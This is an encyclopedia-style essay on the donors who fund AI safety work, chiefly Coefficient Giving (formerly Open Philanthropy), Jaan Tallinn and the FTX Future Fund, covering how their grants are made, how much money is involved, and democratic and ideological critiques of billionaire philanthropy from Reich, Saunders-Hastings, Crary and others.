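# Billionaire philanthropy and its influence on AI safety

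## Who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the loss of human control over it. A small number of private donors, most of whom got rich from technology, supplied much of the money that built the field. The largest donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments and the companies that build AI also pay for some of the work.

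The neighboring field of AI ethics covers research and advocacy on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation. It overlaps with AI safety. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe people in both fields who are concerned with privacy, manipulation, lost jobs and independent audits. They say the safety community stands out for its focus on catastrophe and its close relationship with major donors, which they count among the reasons for its rise.

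Many of those donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists give special weight to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, because either would affect every later generation. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years can also worry about them without being longtermists, because those systems would threaten people alive today.

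Philanthrocapitalism is large-scale giving by the very rich that applies business methods and keeps the donor in charge. Matthew Bishop, a journalist at *The Economist*, popularized the term in 2006, and in 2008 he and the economist Michael Green used it as the title of a book subtitled *How the Rich Can Save the World*. They meant it as praise, but critics of big philanthropy have since used it as a criticism.

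### The donors, from 2000 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first AI safety organization, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005, and a small group of private donors kept it going. The lead donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts his foundation's donations to MIRI at $1.6 million. Yudkowsky also introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor, so from early on his money supported both warnings about AI and its development.

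Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype. Fortune (2020) traced Tallinn's alarm about superhuman AI to an early investment in DeepMind. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and became a prominent donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tallinn's giving grew with the price of cryptocurrency. In 2020 Tallinn made a five-year pledge whose minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, or $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reported $51 million in grants.

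In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute's research program (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The gift brought academic researchers into the field. The institute invited them to propose projects on keeping AI "robust and beneficial" and, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, planned to grant about $6 million in the first wave. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,186,000 for the same round, which it later called the first dedicated round of academic grants in a new field.

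Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It started funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took an interest, and in 2017 it made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Most of its early AI grants were much smaller. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project in California to train software engineers for safety careers. The first cohort had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some at the largest AI companies.

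Two gifts of cryptocurrency wealth then seemed to make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent him the coins unasked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, but that figure depended heavily on the coin's volatile price.

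The second was the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 with colleagues from the movement. It aimed to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and AI was one of its main priorities. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million in grants and investments. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned the day before the company filed for bankruptcy, and warned that many promised grants would go unpaid. Some grantees had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after FTX collapsed.

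The collapse left Open Philanthropy as the dominant funder and damaged the movement's reputation. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage at this point", though Coefficient still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure.

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, saying it had grown beyond a single couple's money. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and outsiders treated the two as one. Coefficient Giving (2025) turned its internal programs into funds that any large donor can join. The change has been modest so far. Other donors provided a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025,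 and roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures. Shortly before the name change, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that Tuna and Moskovitz also covered the organization's operating costs.

### How a grant is made

Coefficient's decision with the largest effect is which causes to fund, which it makes before any grant. It ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much difference more money would make). AI safety is one of more than a dozen causes it has chosen.

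Within a cause, staff choose the grantees. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A staff member, the grant investigator, finds a promising person or organization, holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator looks into the plan, its budget and its risks. For a typical grant, this takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the case and seeks approval. Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the investigators, generally recommends the grant to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a public charity that holds donors' money, which makes its own legal checks and pays the grant. These checks seldom change the outcome. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's staff have conditionally approved have gone ahead, and in most of the exceptions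 the grantee asked for the change. After payment, the investigator checks in with most grantees, commonly every six months. A grantee that wants a renewal goes through another investigation.

The donors used to be much more involved in each grant decision. In its early years, Open Philanthropy required both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director, to sign off on every grant. In 2017 it loosened this with a "50/40/10 rule". For at least half of the money a program officer gave, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case. For up to 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could give the last 10% with little more than basic checks. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that by September 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from one person besides the investigator, and that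 a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was approved 12 days after the first conversation.

Tuna and Moskovitz keep formal power through the boards. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four managers for the company that recommends grants: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of GiveWell. On paper, the couple now exercise control mostly by setting budgets and choosing causes and leaders, while the staff hold much of the day-to-day power. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's AI staff estimated that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

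According to the same post, some AI grants begin as proposals, often reshaped by the investigator, and some renew earlier grants. Increasingly, staff decide what organization the field lacks, recruit a founder and help start it. A commenter who had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, asked why Coefficient needed so many specialists when that fund's temporary recruits could allocate millions after a month or two of study. A Coefficient team leader replied that the other fund responds almost entirely to applications, while designing new organizations takes far more time and knowledge. Designing organizations also gives the funder's staff more say over which questions the field takes up. In his letter, Berger warns colleagues against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

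Outsiders can see most of the grants but less of the reasoning behind them than they once could. In 2014 Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation it held with experts. By 2017 it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. In August of that year, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing personal ties between its staff and its grantees and took down most of the old disclosures. Coefficient Giving's short grant summaries ended in mid-2025, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Coefficient still lists the "vast majority" of grants in its databases, usually within a few months, but withholds some for safety or privacy, or because publicity would make the work less effective. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, explained the last reason more openly: some grantees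 work on contentious political issues, and disclosure could help their opponents prepare. Those grants would be of most interest to a critic who wants to know how donors influence politics.

### How much money there is

Published totals combine money already paid with money promised or only expected. Promised money may never arrive, as the Future Fund's grantees learned. A commitment may also cover several years. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

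| Funder and purpose | Period | Sum | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, all causes | From its start to September 2026 | $7 billion | Given | Smith |
| Coefficient, all causes | 2025 | Over $1 billion | Directed to grantees | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient, all causes | 2026 | $2 billion | Projected | Smith |
| Coefficient, AI safety | 2024 | $168 million | Committed | Coefficient Giving |
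| Coefficient, AI safety | 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient, AI safety | August 2026 alone | $352 million | Committed | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient, AI safety | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Projected | Coefficient Giving |
| Tallinn, all causes | 2024 | $51 million | Granted | Tallinn |

On these figures, AI safety took about a third of Coefficient's money in 2025 and should take about half in 2026. Both shares are rough, because the AI figures count commitments and the totals may not. The lifetime totals also differ. In November 2025, Coefficient said Good Ventures had given over $4 billion with its help. Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research center, later said the couple had given more than $5 billion through the foundation. Smith's $7 billion covers all of Coefficient's donors.

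Coefficient's AI giving grew faster than the organization expected. In March 2026 Berger warned that it might not rise dramatically that year. Six months later, Coefficient had committed more in one month than in all of 2025. That month's commitments included $160 million, 16 times Musk's 2015 gift, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

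Other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to its staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million that year, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of its 89 grantees, classified 86% of the money as AI funding. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief Eric Schmidt, ran a $10 million program. Coefficient's AI commitments in 2025 were more than three times the combined total of these three funders.

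All of this funding is small compared with the industry's spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $52.5 billion of capital spending in 2024, mostly on servers and data centers, which is about 300 times what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. This comparison is crude because many of those servers run search and other services. A narrower comparison is with OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, about 40 times Coefficient's figure. The companies' spending on safety is harder to establish because they seldom report it separately from other research. Pay is a rough indication. Berger writes that some candidates for jobs at Coefficient could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and that Coefficient will not match that pay.

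A donor can therefore be a minor presence in AI and still decide much of what happens in safety work outside AI companies. Berger told Smith that groups such as Redwood "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but the size of the grants makes the claim believable. Redwood received one grant of $36 million in November 2025.

Much larger sums may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger reckoned that if the holders spent a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive around $40 billion annually, still under 10% of American giving. EA Funds is already preparing by replacing its Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, with a fund for AI. *EA Funds is launching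 the Transformative AI Fund* describes this as a bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". Anthropic has since gone public, but most of the $370 billion remains a projection and depends on the price of AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

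### What the dispute is about

Both sides mostly agree that this money shaped the field, but they disagree about whether it should have and what it achieved. Some critics object to the power of donors like Moskovitz and Tallinn, whom nobody elected and voters cannot remove. Others object that the giving favors technical fixes, which leave ownership, income and political power as they are, over redistribution or democratic control of AI. The harshest critics say that donors manufactured the fear of AI catastrophe and so drew attention away from harms that people already suffer.

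Defenders reply that the risks are real and that markets and governments have neglected them. They argue that AI companies gain from moving fast while other people bear much of the danger, and that governments act slowly. Berger argues that the lack of majority support is itself a reason to give, because philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a vote.

Smith raised with Berger the criticism that Silicon Valley's donors spend their money elsewhere while the American democracy that made their fortunes possible may be falling apart. Berger answered that Coefficient does spend on the United States, and that it does not spend more partly because the problem is "not as neglected" as others. That answer is consistent with Coefficient's test for choosing causes, but critics object that a few donors and their staff set the test.

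## The argument that large private giving is undemocratic

Critics of the donors behind AI safety draw on a broader argument about wealth and democracy. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, made the best-known modern version of it in *Just Giving* (2018). Reich starts from political equality, the idea that all citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence public decisions. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he calls big philanthropy "a plutocratic element in democratic society", because it gives people power over public matters based on their wealth.

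Reich compares foundations with companies and governments. A company that sells something nobody wants goes out of business, and voters can remove a politician whose spending they dislike. A foundation has no customers and faces no election. Its grantees know its work best, but they have little reason to criticize it because they hope to receive more money. US law requires a foundation to pay out 5% of its assets each year and file a basic tax form, but requires little other disclosure. The donor can sit on the board, appoint relatives to it and fix the foundation's purpose forever.

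*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, calls his view of accountability too formal. US federal judges aren't elected either, yet informal pressures such as public opinion restrain them. The press, staff and other donors put some of the same pressure on foundations. But judges usually have to publish reasons for their important decisions, while foundations can keep theirs private.

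Reich wants to end the tax deduction for gifts in its present form because it makes all taxpayers contribute to causes the donor picks. He does not want to abolish foundations, which he thinks can justify their place in a democracy by funding long-term experiments that companies and elected officials avoid.

### What taxpayers contribute to a $100 million gift

Suppose a founder gives $100 million of publicly traded shares to a charity in 2026. The founder bought the shares many years ago for almost nothing and has an income of $500 million that year, nearly all of it taxed at the top rate of 37%.

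The gift reduces the founder's income tax by $34.1 million. Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) describes two new limits on the deduction. Donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, which leaves $97.5 million of the $100 million gift deductible. Each deductible dollar saves a donor in the top bracket at most 35 cents, down from 37.

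The founder also avoids tax on the rise in the shares' value. If the founder sold the shares instead, the federal government would take 23.8% of the gain (a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income), or $23.8 million. A public charity pays no tax when it sells the shares, and a private foundation pays very little.

Compared with selling the shares and keeping the proceeds, the gift costs the founder $42.1 million and the Treasury $57.9 million, the sum of the two savings. If the founder would otherwise have kept the shares until death, the Treasury forgoes only the $34.1 million, because US law cancels the income tax on the gain at death. These figures leave out state taxes and the estate tax.

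Few people have enough income to use such a deduction in one year. Mitchell (2025), in *Charitable Contribution Planning Headaches*, says deductions for gifts of appreciated property are capped at 30% of income for public charities and 20% for other charities, which include most family foundations. A founder needs $500 million of income to deduct a $100 million gift to a family foundation in one year. Donors can carry the excess forward for five years, but someone with a large fortune and a modest taxable income may never use it all.

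The founder could instead move the shares into a limited liability company (LLC), as Mark Zuckerberg and some other technology billionaires have done with money meant for good causes. The transfer itself saves no tax, because tax law normally treats an LLC with one owner as part of that owner.

| What the founder does with the shares | Income tax saved | Capital gains tax due | Money for the chosen purpose |
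|---|---|---|---|
| Gives them to a charity | $34.1 million | None | $100 million |
| Puts them in an LLC and holds them | None | None until a sale | $100 million, before tax |
| Puts them in an LLC, sells them and pays for lobbying | None | $23.8 million | $76.2 million |
| Puts them in an LLC, which gives them to a charity | $34.1 million | None | $100 million |

A founder who uses an LLC can invest for profit, lobby and back candidates, and does not have to publish the tax form required of a foundation. Reich thinks donors choose LLCs at least partly to avoid disclosure. His objection to secrecy is stronger for LLCs than for foundations, though his objection to the tax subsidy is weaker. Coefficient Giving is an LLC, but it mostly recommends grants that a foundation or public charity then pays, so the subsidy objection still applies to much of the money.

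Reich also objects that the deduction is worth more to people with higher incomes. In his example from 2017, a $1,000 gift to a food bank cost someone on the median income $850 and someone in the top bracket $610. Most Americans take the standard deduction instead of itemizing their gifts, so they got no tax relief for them. The 2025 law narrowed this gap a little by lowering the top rate of relief and, according to *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025), adding a deduction for people who do not itemize.

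Reich would replace the deduction with a tax credit, for example 25% of any gift, up to $1,000 a year for each donor. The founder's $34.1 million subsidy would shrink to $1,000. But the founder would still decide where $100 million goes, and Reich accepts that this inequality of power would remain even if every subsidy ended.

### How a good gift can still be undemocratic

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, examines that remaining power in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She asks how a gift changes relationships between people who are supposed to be equals, whereas people usually judge a gift by the donor's motives or its results. She identifies two wrongs that even a generous and useful gift can involve.

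One objection is to plutocratic influence, in which a donor takes control of something that citizens should decide together. In an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), Saunders-Hastings gives the example of the Gates Foundation's offer to help US states apply for federal education money if they adopted its priorities. A rich donor's preferences shaped a public service, and voters could not hold the donor to account, even though the officials presumably wanted better schools and nobody took a bribe. Better schools would not remove the objection, because they would not make the donor accountable to voters. *Private virtues, public vices* (Boesch, 2024), a review of her book, quotes her as wanting "to deny that there is anything democratic about the way" such benefits come about.

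The other wrong is paternalism, which Saunders-Hastings defines as an attempt to influence people's choices that also expresses the judgment that they choose less well for themselves than the paternalist would. It does not require force, as in her example of a scholarship whose holders must avoid alcohol, keep a curfew and have no guests in their rooms. The students gain an option that they are free to refuse, but the terms still imply that the donor does not trust them to run their own lives. Boesch doubts that this is always insulting, since the donor may sincerely hold a view about education that students can appreciate only after experiencing it. Saunders-Hastings leaves some room for such cases, because she claims only that donors have a reason to keep paternalism to a minimum.

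Both of these objections would apply even to a donor who got rich in a fair economy. The journalist Anand Giridharadas thinks the source of the fortune is part of the problem. In *Winners Take All*, he writes that the average pretax income of the top 0.001% of Americans has risen more than sevenfold since 1980, while that of the bottom half has hardly changed. The people who gained most now lead many of the efforts to help everyone else. He argues that they choose forms of help that leave their advantages intact, and that their giving improves their image, calms public anger and crowds out public solutions. On this account, a gift can help its recipients while also helping to preserve the rules that left them in need.

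Reich summarizes the argument in *Rob Reich Responds* by saying that a thief who gives away the contents of a stolen wallet has still committed theft. The comparison will persuade only those who already think the donor's fortune is unjust. Giridharadas also claims that the public would get deeper reforms if the rich did less of this kind of giving. He relies largely on portraits of people involved in elite giving, which cannot show what would have happened without it.

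*Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, O'Connor's overview for the British Academy, separates a "democracy critique" from a "system critique" like that of Giridharadas. Donors would go some way toward answering the first by disclosing more and giving grantees a share in decisions. These steps would do little to answer the second, because the economic system that produced the donors' fortunes would stay the same.

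### Whether AI safety is a public matter

Saunders-Hastings has no fixed list of decisions that belong to the public. In her Saunders-Hastings, in *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*

In a reply to a fellow philosopher, she leaves it to the people affected to decide what concerns them in common. As a guide, she suggests that the case for democratic control is weaker when a decision has no significant effects on people who did not choose those effects.

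By that standard AI safety is a public matter. Its donors support it because they think AI could kill or disempower people who have no say in how companies build it. Protecting people from such dangers is a form of security, a basic task of government. Rules for AI companies are also public decisions, and there is a good case that the direction of a technology that may change most people's work and safety is one too. Taking the donors' reasons for giving seriously therefore strengthens the case that other people should share in the decisions.

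The objection applies more strongly to some grants than to others. If a grant pays a mathematician to prove a theorem, everyone else can ignore the result, but a grant to draft an AI law would come much closer to the education example. Coefficient prefers neglected causes, where a dollar achieves more because there is little other money. For the same reason, the dollar also buys more influence. Berger defends what Reich objects to when he argues that philanthropy suits causes that would not win a vote.

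Paternalism is a weaker charge against AI safety funding. Someone who pays for research to prevent an AI catastrophe is trying to protect people from what others might do, and this implies no judgment about how well the people being protected run their own lives. Saunders-Hastings makes a similar exception for donating vaccines to people who could not buy them even if they had the cash. Nobody can buy private protection from a dangerous AI system either. The charge is stronger if donors treat the public's other worries about AI, such as jobs or surveillance, as mistakes about what matters.

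The argument also has some force within AI safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) describes a later account by Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in which foundations often act paternalistically by imposing their own judgment on grantees, even when the grantees consent. Coefficient's staff often reshape proposals before funding them, and Berger's warning against treating grantees like subcontractors suggests that he sees the danger. Saunders-Hastings would limit the tax deduction to unrestricted gifts, which would give grantees more freedom but still let donors choose which organizations to support.

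### Replies from the defenders of philanthropy

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), points out that critics attacked Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark far more than his $59 million estate at Lake Tahoe. He argues that if billionaires are attacked for giving but not for buying yachts, they will buy yachts. O'Keefe, in *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, adds that all spending is an exercise of power, so a gift should need no more justification than a luxury. A commenter on O'Keefe's post replied that a luxury does not take over the work of government. Alexander's warning matters for any reform that might reduce giving, possibly including Reich's tax credit, but it does not address whether donors should have this power.

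Libertarians reply that people have a right to give away what they own. This is a good argument against banning large gifts, but Reich and Saunders-Hastings do not propose a ban. It also does not justify the subsidy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, libertarian principles count against subsidizing philanthropy, because the state then interferes with some people's liberty for the benefit of others.

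Alexander makes a better argument from pluralism, that a society with many independent funders is less exposed to the mistakes of any one of them, including the government. After President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for stem cell research in 2001, for example, billionaires helped sustain the field. Having many funders also answers part of the objection, since a grantee with several possible funders depends less on each. But the argument applies poorly to AI safety because the field has one dominant funder.

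Alexander also says that billionaire philanthropy is too small to threaten anyone. He put it at about $10 billion a year, against a federal budget of $4 trillion. *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in Their Altruism* gives a similar ratio for 2024, with $16 billion from the top 50 donors and a budget of almost $7 trillion. But these totals don't show how much one donor can matter in a particular field. By Alexander's own estimate, one foundation's $600 million climate pledge was almost twice what the federal government spent in a year on programs aimed mainly at climate change. He blames the government for neglecting the field, and he may be right, but the donor still has great influence over it.

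His appeal to opinion polls is weaker, because popularity is different from accountability. In 2019 Congress had an approval rating of 19%, far below that of Bill Gates. But Zuckerberg scored only 24% and had just as much freedom to give as Gates.

The argument about foreigners and future people does address the objection. Alexander estimates that about 0.9% of the US government's budget goes to global health and development, compared with about 25% of billionaire giving. O'Keefe asks why US voters should count as the relevant public, when they are a small and unusually rich part of humanity. This is a good question for AI safety, because a system built in California could harm people in every country, and people not yet born. It undermines the assumption that a decision becomes democratic once the US government makes it. But it doesn't give donors a mandate, since foreigners did not choose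 Moskovitz and Tuna either. Donors could share the choice more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal for forums in which the global poor would help direct donations. No forum can include future people, so any donor or government has to guess at their interests.

O'Keefe also argues that American democracy has already approved private philanthropy, because elected legislators wrote the tax rules that encourage it. If the political process is too flawed for that approval to count, he argues, there is little reason to trust the same process to spend the money better. This is a strong answer to the claim that the subsidy itself lacks democratic authority. It is less convincing about particular uses of the money, since a vote for a charitable deduction in 1917 has little bearing on who should set priorities for AI. Saunders-Hastings replies that communities affected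 by philanthropy do complain about it, and that a general permission from national lawmakers does not answer their complaints.

The most direct reply to the objection accepts that large gifts are undemocratic but holds that some are justified anyway. Many democratic theorists, including Joshua Cohen and Thomas Christiano, allow the most basic demands of justice to outweigh political equality. This is one reason people who believe in democracy can also support courts that overrule elected majorities. The same reasoning could justify a gift if it can prevent mass death that governments would otherwise fail to prevent. Saunders-Hastings also concedes that elite philanthropy can sometimes counterbalance stronger undemocratic influences, which in AI would most obviously be the companies that build it.

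This exception has no precise boundary, and the donor who relies on it usually judges whether the stakes are high enough. It also covers only gifts that reduce the danger. A donor who is wrong about the danger, or whose grants don't reduce it, has used undemocratic power without the result that was supposed to excuse it.

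## The argument that donors favor technical fixes over redistribution and democracy

Reich and Saunders-Hastings object to large gifts whatever the money pays for. Other critics object to what AI safety donors in particular have chosen to support. They say the money favors technical fixes, such as research on making AI systems follow instructions reliably, over efforts to change who owns AI, who profits from it and who decides how companies use it. Most versions of the argument share four steps:

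1. The donors made their fortunes under the present economic order and have reasons to think well of it.
2. They fund people who share their outlook.
3. That outlook treats the danger from AI as a technical problem.
4. Questions of ownership, labor and democratic control therefore get less attention.

The argument counts as a criticism only if donors have reduced the attention paid to redistribution and democracy, and if those subjects deserve more attention than they get. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

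### How a fortune might shape an outlook

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that philanthropists have conservative biases, drawing on Roman giving and the American fortunes of the Gilded Age, in a post that Jacobine (2024) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Billionaire philanthropy*. He does not accuse effective altruists of greed, but writes that most people "find it hard to think ill of the institutions that raised us up". He also thinks donors apply the methods that made them successful in one industry to fields that work differently. For AI safety, this habit explains the preference for technical fixes better than loyalty to capitalism does. Loyalty might lead a donor to avoid redistribution, but it doesn't explain paying for mathematics and computer science. A founder who got rich by writing software could see AI as an engineering problem without any wish to protect a fortune.

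Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, puts more weight on the ideas themselves. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that longtermism attracts rich backers because it exempts from criticism the economy that made them rich. Donors can then see their success as a sign that they should save the world, rather than ask whether they share the blame for its injustices. She accepts that many of them are sincere. On her account, nobody has to plan this result, because wealthy people more readily support ideas that don't threaten their wealth. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why these donors chose AI over other causes that leave the economy alone, such as opera houses or cancer research.

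Blunt, in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Crary's case against capitalism. He thinks effective altruists treat power as a harmless tool, and have therefore absorbed the worldview of their very rich patrons too readily. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a comfortable life if you become his slave, and promises to use his power over you only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because the billionaire could break the promise at any time. He worries about who can restrain powerful people, however good their intentions.

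### How an outlook might lead to technical remedies

The most detailed account of step 3, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021), came from inside the field. When it was first published, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Tallinn had supported both institutes.

In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe a "techno-utopian approach" that they say has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, and transhumanism, the view that using technology to move beyond the human condition is valuable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute, built this outlook into his definition of existential risk. He counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as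 an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life on Earth without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Someone who accepts this definition cannot want to stop technology permanently. Cremer and Kemp add that many writers in the field think stopping it is infeasible. The remaining option is to develop safe versions of dangerous technologies before the unsafe ones arrive. They find this pattern in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century. Ord acknowledges that slowing AI could reduce the danger, but his recommendations favor research on aligned AI over delay or democratic control. A think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, then gave British policymakers similar advice.

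Cremer and Kemp explain convincingly how contested values can enter an analysis of risk that looks neutral. Their account is less informative about donors. They say that billionaires and millionaires support the field disproportionately, and that its outlook seems to appeal to funders such as Karnofsky. But Bostrom published his founding papers in 2002 and 2003, years before most of the money arrived, so the money cannot have produced the outlook.

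The field has also become more willing to consider pausing or halting AI development, neither of which is a technical fix. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Buterin had funded, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky has gone much further, urging the United States to halt AI research and destroy rogue data centers by airstrike.

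Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks seriously, but they think the focus on extinction gives a false impression of neutrality. Almost everyone opposes extinction, so a donor who works to prevent it seems to take no political side. Yet if a calculation includes trillions of future people, even a small chance of extinction outweighs any injustice to people alive today. They say this focus appeals to companies and officials because it promises technical solutions and spares them "the harder task of democratic legitimation".

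These critics also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. But they confuse the cost of a catastrophe with the cost of preventing one. A pause in training, or a law that let a government block new models, would cut into profits long before any catastrophe.

Loi and colleagues' better argument is that longtermists may overlook one route to disaster. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. This is harder to model than an AI system escaping control, so people who like models may neglect it. Loi and colleagues admit that it would take empirical research to establish how common this bias is. But if they are right, even donors who care only about extinction have a reason to spend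 more on democratic institutions.

### Crary's argument about AI companies

In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary extended her criticism to the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human intelligence in most or all domains. She argues that longtermism lets their leaders believe AGI matters more than the harm they are doing now through biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. In her account, billionaires fund the institutes that make this belief respectable, and building AGI then passes for philanthropy. Musk has said of his own businesses, "They are philanthropy." Crary calls this reputation laundering on an unprecedented scale.

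She also doubts that AGI is coming. An explosion of technological progress would depend on models that improve themselves, and she thinks self-improvement would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She sees no clear reason to expect language models to become agents.

This part of Crary's argument is out of date, because the AI agents in use in 2026 plan and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. She could reply that these agents still don't reflect on their impulses in her sense. But a system can be dangerous without that kind of reflection, and one that competently pursues a goal without considering whether it should may be more dangerous for that reason.

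Her moral argument does not depend on this doubt. She says that the happiness of digital beings in a distant future cannot justify neglecting people whom AI harms now. This is a good answer to an executive who uses the far future as an excuse, but a weaker one to AI safety donors in general, who can fear AI without being longtermists. Even Cremer and Kemp see a strong case for worrying about extinction under other theories of value.

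Crary also tends to treat the people building AGI and the people paying to restrain it as one group. She claims that those who warn of an AI catastrophe often try to block regulation aimed at other harms. She supports this with a quotation that ranks racial justice and related issues below the danger of machines taking over. The quotation is dismissive, but it does not show anyone trying to block regulation.

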